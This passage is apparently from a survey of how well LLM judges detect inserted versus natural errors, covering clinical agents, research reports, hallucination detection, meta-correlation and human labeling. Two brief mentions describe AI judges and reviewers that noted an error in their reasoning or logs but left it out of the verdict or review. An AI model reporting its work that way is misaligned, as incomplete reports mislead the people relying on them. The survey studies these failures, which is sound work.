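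A difference of three transcripts is too small to show that Claude is worse. Even if Claude missed the same two transcripts as another judge plus three more, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.25. On 16 transcripts edited to satisfy the rubric, Claude judged 15 correctly and Gemini 12, so Claude had a lower detection rate but also raised fewer false alarms than Gemini.

The harness also tested four judges on student essays, scored from 1 to 6, and on two safety benchmarks with mostly yes-or-no verdicts. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for these tests, except on AgentHarm, where the team replaced it with Opus because Sonnet's written reasoning often contradicted its score. The table gives the average share of verdicts that matched the expected one.

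| Change to the text | Student essays | FORTRESS (security risks) | HarmBench (harmful content) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated run) | 37.5% | 83.3% | 68.2% |
| Three changes of spacing or indentation | 35.0% to 52.5% | 72.5% to 82.5% | 50.0% to 61.7% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 57.5% | 71.7% |
| Rewritten to reverse the correct label | not tested | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The paper concludes that formatting changes disrupt judges more than paraphrases do. The essay results don't really support this, because the judges matched the expected score only 37.5% of the time when nothing had changed, and did better than that with two of the three formatting changes. On FORTRESS, paraphrases disrupted the judges more than formatting did. Only HarmBench shows the claimed pattern, with formatting scores 7 to 18 points below those for repeated runs.

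The last row is most relevant to inserted errors. When the software rewrote FORTRESS answers so that the verdict should reverse, the judges were right half the time, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. The paper still describes judges as robust on this benchmark.

Each judge saw only about ten items per test, which is enough to identify a judge that nearly always fails but too few to rank the four judges. One item moves a score by about 10 points. Some HarmBench tests probably used 15 items, since they have scores such as 53.33%. On the reversed FORTRESS answers, the lowest score was 30% (95% Wilson interval 11% to 60%) and the highest was 70% (40% to 89%), so those two judges could be equally good. Even a judge that passed all ten items could still fail more than a quarter of the time.

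### Medical agents

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* uses a much larger set of transcripts. Its author, Neda Ghafouri, started with 193 correct transcripts of agents working with electronic health records and made 416 faulty copies, each with one of eight kinds of error. Six open-weight judges graded the originals and the copies separately. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate on the originals when the judge was asked to check each step.

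| What the judge saw | Errors that left the final answer unchanged | Errors that changed the final answer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the data the agent received | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

A judge that sees only the final answer can't detect an error that doesn't change that answer. But judges shown only the answer did no better when the error had changed it, presumably because they had no patient data to check it against. Seeing the agent's reasoning made judges worse at spotting misreported values, perhaps because the reasoning made the false values look justified.

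When given all the information, the judges flagged at least 93% of wrong patients, doses, units and codes, but only 49% of misreported values. In nine of 40 reviewed transcripts that judges had wrongly called safe, the judge had mentioned in its explanation that the value contradicted the record. In FBI, GPT-4-Turbo also sometimes described a mistake without lowering the score.

MedGemma, a model trained for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none. Nine cases are too few to estimate a precise miss rate, but MedGemma also did worse overall than Gemma 3, the general-purpose model of the same size.

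A program that checked fixed rules caught every skipped laboratory test but no wrong codes. A majority vote of the judges caught every wrong code and 95% of the skipped tests. Together, the program and the majority vote caught 97% of all the errors, counting an error as caught if either one flagged the transcript.

### Research agents and scientific papers

*Time to REFLECT* tests 14 judges on agents that search for information and write long reports. Each of its 472 pairs contains an original and a version with errors in the agent's reasoning (140 pairs), tool use (132) or final report (200). A judge succeeds only if it scores the original higher, so ties count as failures. gpt-oss-120b had the highest success rate on reasoning errors (45.7%), and GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest on errors in tool use (54.5%) and reports (47.5%).

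The researchers then had four judges score single steps or passages instead of whole transcripts or reports. These are the results with a rubric.

| Judge | Reasoning, whole transcript | Reasoning, single steps | Whole report | Single passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
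| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |

Judges clearly succeeded more often when they scored smaller pieces, but some of the gain may come from having fewer ties. Ties count as failures, so a judge that always gave both versions the same score would get 0%, while one that gave random scores and never tied would succeed half the time. An accuracy of 55% could therefore come from a judge that detects many errors and ties on the rest, or from one that is close to guessing. Judging the whole report still worked better for some errors, such as drifting off topic, which are hard to see in a single passage.

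Tests on scientific papers give very different detection rates. *ProReviewer* (2026) ran automatic reviewers on 115 papers, each with one inserted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best reviewer listed the error among the weaknesses for only 27% of the papers. In some of the failures, the reviewer had noted the error in its working log but left it out of the review. The best system in the test by Nguyen and colleagues reached 71.6%, but many of the errors in that test were local, such as a reversed sign in an equation, so the two rates aren't comparable.

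*From Prose to Properties* (2026) gave LLM judges and an ordinary program the same evidence about research claims, some with inserted faults. The program found more of the faults. When the researchers ran a judge five times on each of 504 sets of evidence, it gave the same verdict every time on 396 (79%). When the judge could use a calculator, it did so on only 259 (51%).

### What recurs and what can't be compared

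Judges often find it harder to detect missing content than false content. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), judges found most of the false findings inserted into radiology reports but undercounted missing findings when a report lacked more than one. Ghafouri cites a study of clinical notes in which judges detected added or altered content but did little better than chance on omissions. The missing clarifying questions in *RankJudge* fit this pattern. However, judges flagged 95% of the skipped laboratory tests, probably because the task made clear which test the agent needed.

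Changing the material given to the judge also seems to help more than rewording its instructions. In the medical test, adding the data that the agent received improved the overall result by 0.39, while rewording the instructions changed it by at most 0.10.

The scores themselves are much harder to compare, because success means something different in each test.

| Test | What counts as success | Result from guessing | Best LLM judge |
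|---|---|---|---|
| Gharsallah and colleagues | Scores fall in step with the damage | Correlation of 0 | −0.74 |
| Lee and colleagues | The verdict follows the swapped reference | 50% | 95% to 99.7%, depending on the dataset and swap |
| Tang and colleagues | Right conversation, turn and flaw | Below 7% | Rating of 1959 |
| *Judge Reliability Harness*, faulty transcripts | The judge flags the violation | 50% | 87.5% |
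| *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate | 0 | 0.81 |
| *Time to REFLECT* | The original scores strictly higher | 0% to 50%, depending on ties | 45.7% to 54.5% |

Labelling errors by severity doesn't solve this. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserts subtle, clear and blatant errors into papers, but states that these levels are comparable only within one type of error.

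Even the ranking of the judges can reverse from one test to another. In *RankJudge*, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and gpt-oss-120b second from last. On the reasoning errors in *Time to REFLECT*, gpt-oss-120b came first with 45.7%, while Gemini scored 24.1%. This may be partly because gpt-oss-120b reports errors more readily. In the medical test, it had the highest detection rate of the six judges (96%) but also the highest false-alarm rate (14%). *Time to REFLECT* scores judges on how they react to errors but doesn't measure how often they react to harmless changes.

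## Comparing inserted errors with human-annotated benchmarks

A judge that catches inserted errors may still miss natural errors, the mistakes that models make in ordinary use. A tester can check for this by running the same judge on a human-annotated benchmark.

Comparing the two tests means checking whether they rank judges in the same order, whether inserted errors are as hard to find as natural ones, and whether inserted errors cover the kinds of error that actually occur. A test set can do well on one check and badly on another. For example, if inserted errors are much easier to find than natural ones, every judge's score will be too high, but the ranking may still be right.

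### Meta-correlation

Eigler and colleagues compare rankings with a measure they call meta-correlation. They had a language model rewrite reference texts at six damage levels, from 0 (a paraphrase) to 5 (seriously false content). They then calculated two rank correlations for each metric they tested:

r_hum = ρ(metric's scores for real outputs, human ratings)

r_syn = ρ(metric's scores for damaged texts, −damage level)

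The minus sign makes both values positive for a good metric, since its scores should fall as the damage increases. The meta-correlation is the rank correlation between the two lists of results:

MC = ρ(r_hum for every metric, r_syn for every metric)

Here is an example with four imaginary metrics.

| Metric | r_hum | r_syn |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.60 |
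| D | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The metrics are in the same order in both columns except that A and B swap places, so the meta-correlation is 0.8. Every metric looks better on the damaged texts, but the meta-correlation uses only the order, so it can't show whether the inserted errors are too easy.

Eigler and colleagues used three open-weight models as generators, each with and without examples in the prompt. The table gives the range of results.

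| Task | Material | Meta-correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Regional knowledge, in Czech and Slovak | 0.77 to 0.96 |
| Question answering | Regional knowledge, in Ukrainian | 0.61 to 0.82 |
| Question answering | The same questions in English translation | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| Question answering | MOCHA, a set of reading-comprehension answers | 0.21 to 0.87 |
| Summarisation | RoSE, a set of news summaries | 0.04 to 0.83 |
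| Translation | Czech to Ukrainian | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Translation | Four other language pairs | 0.54 at most |

The meta-correlation depended heavily on the choice of generator. With examples in the prompt, it was 0.04 on the news summaries for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.83 for Qwen 3 30B. Without human ratings, a builder could not have known which generator to trust. Eigler and colleagues accept that a new task may still need a small human pilot.

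The high value for Czech to Ukrainian is partly due to a software fault. ROUGE's default tokenizer, which splits text into words, discards Cyrillic letters, so ROUGE failed on Ukrainian in both tests. This made it easy for the two rankings to agree. Eigler and colleagues suggest that metrics are hard to rank on English to Czech because the translation systems are all good, and easier to rank on pairs where the systems vary more in quality. But English to Icelandic, one of their examples of a more varied pair, has about the same values (0.27 to 0.51) as English to Czech (0.28 to 0.49).

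Any group of clearly bad metrics can raise a meta-correlation in the same way. If the inserted errors separated six good metrics from six bad ones but ordered the metrics within each group randomly, the meta-correlation would still average 0.76. This may explain some of the high values Eigler and colleagues found, since they included several configurations of each metric and BLEU agreed poorly with both the human ratings and the damage levels.

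The evaluators ranked were BLEU, ROUGE, chrF, METEOR, BERTScore, COMET and BLEURT, none of which is an LLM judge. A developer choosing between two strong LLM judges needs a correct ranking of good evaluators, and these results provide little evidence about that.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for 13 LLM judges in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, but measured consistency instead of using inserted errors. They showed each judge pairs of answers in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts. Judges with more conflicts also made more mistakes on two benchmarks with known labels (rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.89). The judges ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these correlations may again mostly reflect the difference between weak and strong models. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a judge that always chose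 the longer answer would give the same verdict in both orders.

### A ranking that reversed

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tests six ways of detecting answers that a supplied document doesn't support, using four datasets. One of them, HaluEval, contains wrong answers that ChatGPT was asked to write. The other three (RAGTruth, Dolly and the paper's own TRIVIA+) contain natural errors that people labelled.

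Three of the methods were LLM judges that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with different prompts. Two were versions of SelfCheckGPT, which asks a model the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree. The last was a detector the researchers made by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on training examples from each dataset. The table gives F1 scores.

| Method | HaluEval | RAGTruth | Dolly | TRIVIA+ |
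|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, plain prompt | 82.5% | 61.7% | 65.1% | 69.4% |
| Judge, prompt with examples | 82.8% | 62.8% | 64.6% | 69.2% |
| Judge, automatically improved prompt | 84.3% | 53.8% | 64.5% | 67.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT with a GPT model | 87.0% | 34.2% | 66.4% | 61.4% |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 86.9% | 34.6% | 66.7% | 67.5% |
| Trained detector | 99.6% | 67.1% | not tested | 66.3% |

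The judge with the plain prompt came last on HaluEval and first on TRIVIA+. The rank correlation between HaluEval and TRIVIA+ is −0.89, and between HaluEval and RAGTruth it is −0.09. Five of the six methods scored within about three points of each other on TRIVIA+, so their order there doesn't mean much. Even so, anyone who had used HaluEval to choose a method for these natural errors would have been misled.

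Comparing the three prompts for the same judge is closest to the choice a developer usually faces. The automatically improved prompt did best of the three on HaluEval but worst on every natural set, although the difference on Dolly was tiny.

This reversal may not occur with carefully made minimal pairs, but it shows that a ranking based on artificial errors needs checking before anyone relies on it.

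### Are inserted errors easier to find?

Chen and colleagues conclude that errors made on request are easier to detect than natural ones, and the F1 scores seem to support this. But F1, unlike balanced accuracy, depends on the share of wrong answers, which was 50% in HaluEval and about 18% in the RAGTruth test data. The table gives balanced accuracy for two of the methods, calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

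| Dataset | Wrong answers in the test data | Judge, plain prompt | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 50% | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| RAGTruth | 18% | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Dolly | 43% | 0.69 | not tested |
| TRIVIA+ | 35% | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The judge did about as well on RAGTruth as on HaluEval. If only 18% of HaluEval's answers had been wrong, the judge's F1 there would have been about 59%, slightly below the 61.7% it scored on RAGTruth. But the errors in Dolly and TRIVIA+ were harder for it to detect.

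The trained detector's drop is much larger, and the different shares of wrong answers can't explain it. The detector was trained on HaluEval's own training examples, so it could learn to identify wrong answers from clues such as length. The judge had no such training. This difference probably explains why the detector was almost perfect on HaluEval but no better than the judge on natural errors.

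HaluEval also has much shorter documents than TRIVIA+, averaging 344 characters compared with about 9,300. One model wrote all of HaluEval's wrong answers, while TRIVIA+ has answers from three models. Longer documents made detection harder, but they account for only part of the gap. On TRIVIA+ documents under 1,000 characters, the trained detector's F1 was still only 72.5%. On those over 5,000 characters, it fell to 50.4%, while the judge scored 62.1%.

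Errors that people insert can be harder to detect than natural ones. For *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) paid crowd workers to insert a single error into a news summary with the smallest possible edit, which produced 889 minimal pairs. They tested 12 metrics, none of them an LLM judge. In the larger part of the test set, where the researchers assigned the type of error, the metrics' AUROC ranged from 51% to 72%. On QAGS-C, a set of model-written summaries from the same news source, most scores were between 70% and 84%.

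Minimal pairs explain part of this difference. AUROC compares each faulty summary with every sound one, including summaries of other articles. Suppose a metric's scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9 depending on the article, and an inserted error always lowers them by 0.02. The metric would score every altered summary below its own original, but its AUROC would be only about 55%. The results were somewhat similar for BARTScore, a metric based on a language model's word probabilities, which gave the altered summary a lower score in 91.9% of the pairs with assigned error types but had an AUROC of 60.1%.

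Natural errors rarely come with a corrected version of the same answer, so most human-annotated benchmarks allow only unpaired comparisons. If the pairwise detection rate for inserted errors is higher than the AUROC for natural ones, that does not show that the inserted errors were easier to detect.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) compared inserted and natural bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience inserted the bugs. The natural bugs came from answers that an earlier reviewer had rated poorly because of a clear problem. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find and more severe on average.

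The way the researchers chose the bugs favoured this result. The natural set included only bugs that someone had already found, so it left out the ones that reviewers miss. The researchers also asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts, although they didn't strictly enforce this. A random sample of natural bugs might have been harder to find, and inserted bugs without the check would probably have been easier.

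Inserted errors therefore don't seem to be easier or harder to detect than natural ones in general. Their difficulty depends on who inserts them and with what instructions, and the difficulty of a set of natural errors depends on how people found them.

### Do they cover the errors that occur?

Even if inserted errors are as hard to detect as natural ones, they may be the wrong kinds of error. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of tests for false and unsupported claims, sorts these tests by the source of their errors, which can be natural, semi-natural (or induced) or synthetic. Inserted errors are synthetic. The table applies these categories to questions about Apollo 11.

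| Source | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Collect a chatbot's ordinary answers and mark the mistakes | Closest to what users see | The builder can't control which errors appear |
| Induced | Remove the document that contains the landing date, then ask for the date | The model still makes the mistake itself | Overrepresents the mistakes that this condition causes |
| Synthetic | Change 1969 to 1968 in a correct answer | The builder chooses the kinds of error and how many of each | The errors reflect the builder's method |

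Belikova and Rykov warn that results on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones. They classify HaluEval as synthetic. A related set, HaluEval-Wild, counts as semi-natural because it uses real questions that researchers selected as likely to cause mistakes.

The instructions alone can change the mix of errors. In the part of BUMP where workers were told which type of error to insert, 14% of the errors were pronouns or other references that pointed to the wrong thing or to nothing. When Ma and colleagues let other workers insert any error they liked, only 1 of 196 errors was of this type, while 32% introduced a person, object or quantity that wasn't in the article. Neither mix may match the errors that models make. A summarisation model also assigned lower probability to the altered summaries than to the summaries it wrote itself.

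A mismatch between inserted and natural errors does more harm if a developer uses the inserted errors to improve the judge. McAleese and colleagues trained their critic mostly on inserted bugs, and it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. On natural bugs, one version could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT, although the researchers also attribute this to its more cautious style and smaller training budget. A developer who repeatedly adjusts a judge's prompt to raise its score on an inserted set could cause the same problem.

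Some natural errors would be hard to think of in advance. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at KAIST, Google and Universitas Gadjah Mada, contains cultural and linguistic errors in long answers about life in four countries. In one story set in Indonesia, a model described the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, but many Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and spirits. Someone from another country inserting errors would probably never include this kind, and judges often miss it. The six best judges found 36% to 72% of plain language mistakes, but only 25% to 55% of errors in what something symbolises and 19% to 31% of cases where essential cultural context was missing.

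If a builder knows how common each kind of natural error is, it is possible to adjust the overall detection rate:

expected detection rate = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Each w is the share of natural errors that are of one kind, and each d is the judge's detection rate for inserted errors of that kind. Suppose a judge catches 90% of wrong dates and 30% of missing facts. A test with equal numbers of each gives a detection rate of 60%. If 20% of the natural errors are wrong dates and 80% are missing facts, the expected detection rate for natural errors is 42%.

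The adjustment can't account for errors that the test leaves out. If a quarter of natural errors belong to neither kind, the 42% applies only to the other three quarters, and the overall rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 57%. The adjustment also assumes that inserted errors of each kind are as hard to find as natural ones.

### Human labels need checking too

When the two tests disagree, the human labels may be at fault rather than the inserted errors. Feng and colleagues note that annotators disagree with each other, overlook small errors in long answers, and may prefer an answer that matches their own false beliefs.

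Twenty graduate-level annotators compared pairs of answers to 50 questions. Two different people judged each pair, one in each order. Their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 33.2% when all the answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts conflicted less often, on 7.2% and 25.0% of pairs in the full test. However, both verdicts on each pair came from the same model, whereas the human verdicts came from different people. Some of the conflicts may also reflect answers so close in quality that a reasonable person could prefer either.

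People can also agree on a label because they all missed the error. For JuICE, two native speakers and two LLM judges independently marked errors in each of 1,050 answers. People then reviewed what the others had marked. In the Bengali answers, people marked an average of 2.9 errors per answer and Gemini 3 Pro marked 9.5. In the answers about the United States, people marked more than Gemini (2.4 compared with 1.6).

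Across the seven combinations of country and language, reviewers accepted 84% to 91% of the errors Gemini marked, but only 64% to 87% of those another person had marked. This suggests that people had missed many real errors. However, a higher proportion of the errors Gemini marked were obvious mistakes, which are easier to agree on, and its explanations may have persuaded some reviewers.

The judges also missed many of the errors that people had marked, and none caught more than 48% of them. On the full set of errors marked by people and models, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest F1, at 0.51. Its predecessor had helped to mark those errors, so *JuICE* also gives results for the human-marked errors alone. On that subset, Gemma 4 31B had the highest F1, at 0.26, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.25. These scores are hard to interpret because a judge loses precision whenever it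 reports a real error that only a model had marked.

McAleese and colleagues found missed errors in OpenAI's own training data. They took answers that a contractor had rated "flawless" and asked an AI critic to look for problems. People who reviewed the flagged answers found a problem that substantially lowered the rating in 24% of them. In a separate check without the critic, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since the critic had selected the first group for suspected problems. They still show that one reader's approval is weak evidence that an answer has no errors.

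Labels are more reliable when several people annotate each item. When Chen and colleagues trained annotators for TRIVIA+, individuals were right about 77% of the time, compared with 89% when two agreed, so they collected between two and six labels per item. Using a language model to do this labeling is risky. Their judge with examples in its prompt had an F1 of 92.9% when scored against an LLM's labels, but only 69.2% against the human labels.

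Asking people to mark the exact location of an error creates further disagreement. Belikova and Rykov compared 6,280 pairs of annotations in which two people had marked the same answer differently. In 22% of the pairs, one person had marked a narrower part of the same passages. They also tested 376 cases where one person's marks lay inside the combined marks of the others. In these cases, a rule that required identical boundaries gave an average score of 0.03, while one that measured overlapping characters gave 0.61. Whoever inserts an error already knows which words changed.

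Feng and colleagues estimate that the 19,500 comparisons in their test would take people 100 days and cost about $82,000, while a cheap model can make them for less than $7. Their annotators took 10.4 minutes for each difficult comparison, and at that speed the estimate works out at about $24 an hour. However, checking a set of inserted errors does not require 19,500 human comparisons.

### When natural errors are too rare

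Some errors are so rare that collecting even a small sample from ordinary answers is impractical. McAleese and colleagues inserted bugs partly because many ordinary answers contain no serious problem. Suppose one medical answer in 200 contains a dangerous dose. To find 50 examples, annotators would have to read about 10,000 answers, which would take nearly 1,700 hours at ten minutes each. A benchmark builder could instead insert a dangerous dose into each of 50 correct answers.

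This is a good reason to use inserted errors for rare and serious mistakes, but a weaker reason to avoid natural errors altogether, because common mistakes are much cheaper to collect.

Benchmark builders can also look for errors in answers that are likely to contain them. For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues kept questions for which one model's answer shared few words with the correct answer. This could exclude subtle errors that reuse the correct wording, although the detectors in their tests did about equally well at different levels of overlap. Selecting only answers that a judge has flagged would be worse, because it would leave out the errors the judge missed.

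### Using both kinds of error

The two kinds of test work best together. Inserted errors can show which defects a judge misses, while a small natural sample can show whether the inserted set is realistic. One way to combine them is:

1. Draw a random sample of the product's real answers, large enough to contain about 50 errors. If 10% of answers are faulty, this takes about 500.
2. Have two people mark the errors independently, with the source documents available and before they see any judge's verdict. Then show them the errors that only a judge reported, and keep a separate record of the ones they accept.
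3. Match each natural error to one of the inserted defects, and count those that match none.
4. Correct each natural error with the smallest possible edit to make a minimal pair, as Amrhein and colleagues did for translations.
5. Run all the candidate judges on both sets with the same prompt and scoring rule. Compare their detection rates for each kind of error, their false-alarm rates and their order.

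If two people each read 500 answers at ten minutes per answer, they would spend about 167 hours in total. This would cost around $4,000 at $24 an hour, and much more if the readers were specialists.

A sample of 50 natural errors can reveal only large differences in detection rate. If a judge catches 30 of them, the 95% Wilson interval for its detection rate is 46% to 72%. A rate of 90% on the inserted errors would then be too optimistic, but a rate of 70% could be accurate. The sample is also too small to rank ten similar judges, though it can show that the judge with the best score on inserted errors is much worse than its rivals on natural ones.

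Some results should make a builder distrust the inserted set, and one should make the builder recheck the human labels.

| Result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The judges' order is clearly different on natural errors | The inserted set rewards something other than finding real mistakes | Choose a judge using the natural errors, and check the altered answers for clues |
| Judges catch far more inserted errors than natural ones of the same kind | The inserted errors are too obvious | Use the natural errors as models for new ones |
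| Many natural errors match none of the defects | The list of defects is incomplete | Add the most common and most harmful missing kinds |
| A new prompt raises the score on inserted errors but not on natural ones | The developer has tuned the judge to the test set | Test the prompt on new items from a different generator |
| Readers accept many errors that only the judges found | The human labels are incomplete | Correct the labels before blaming the inserted set |

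The natural sample works as a check only if the developer doesn't use it to tune the judge. The developer also needs to replace it when the product switches to a new model, which may make different mistakes. The inserted set can stay the same for longer, which lets the developer tell whether a change to the judge has made it worse at finding a particular kind of error.
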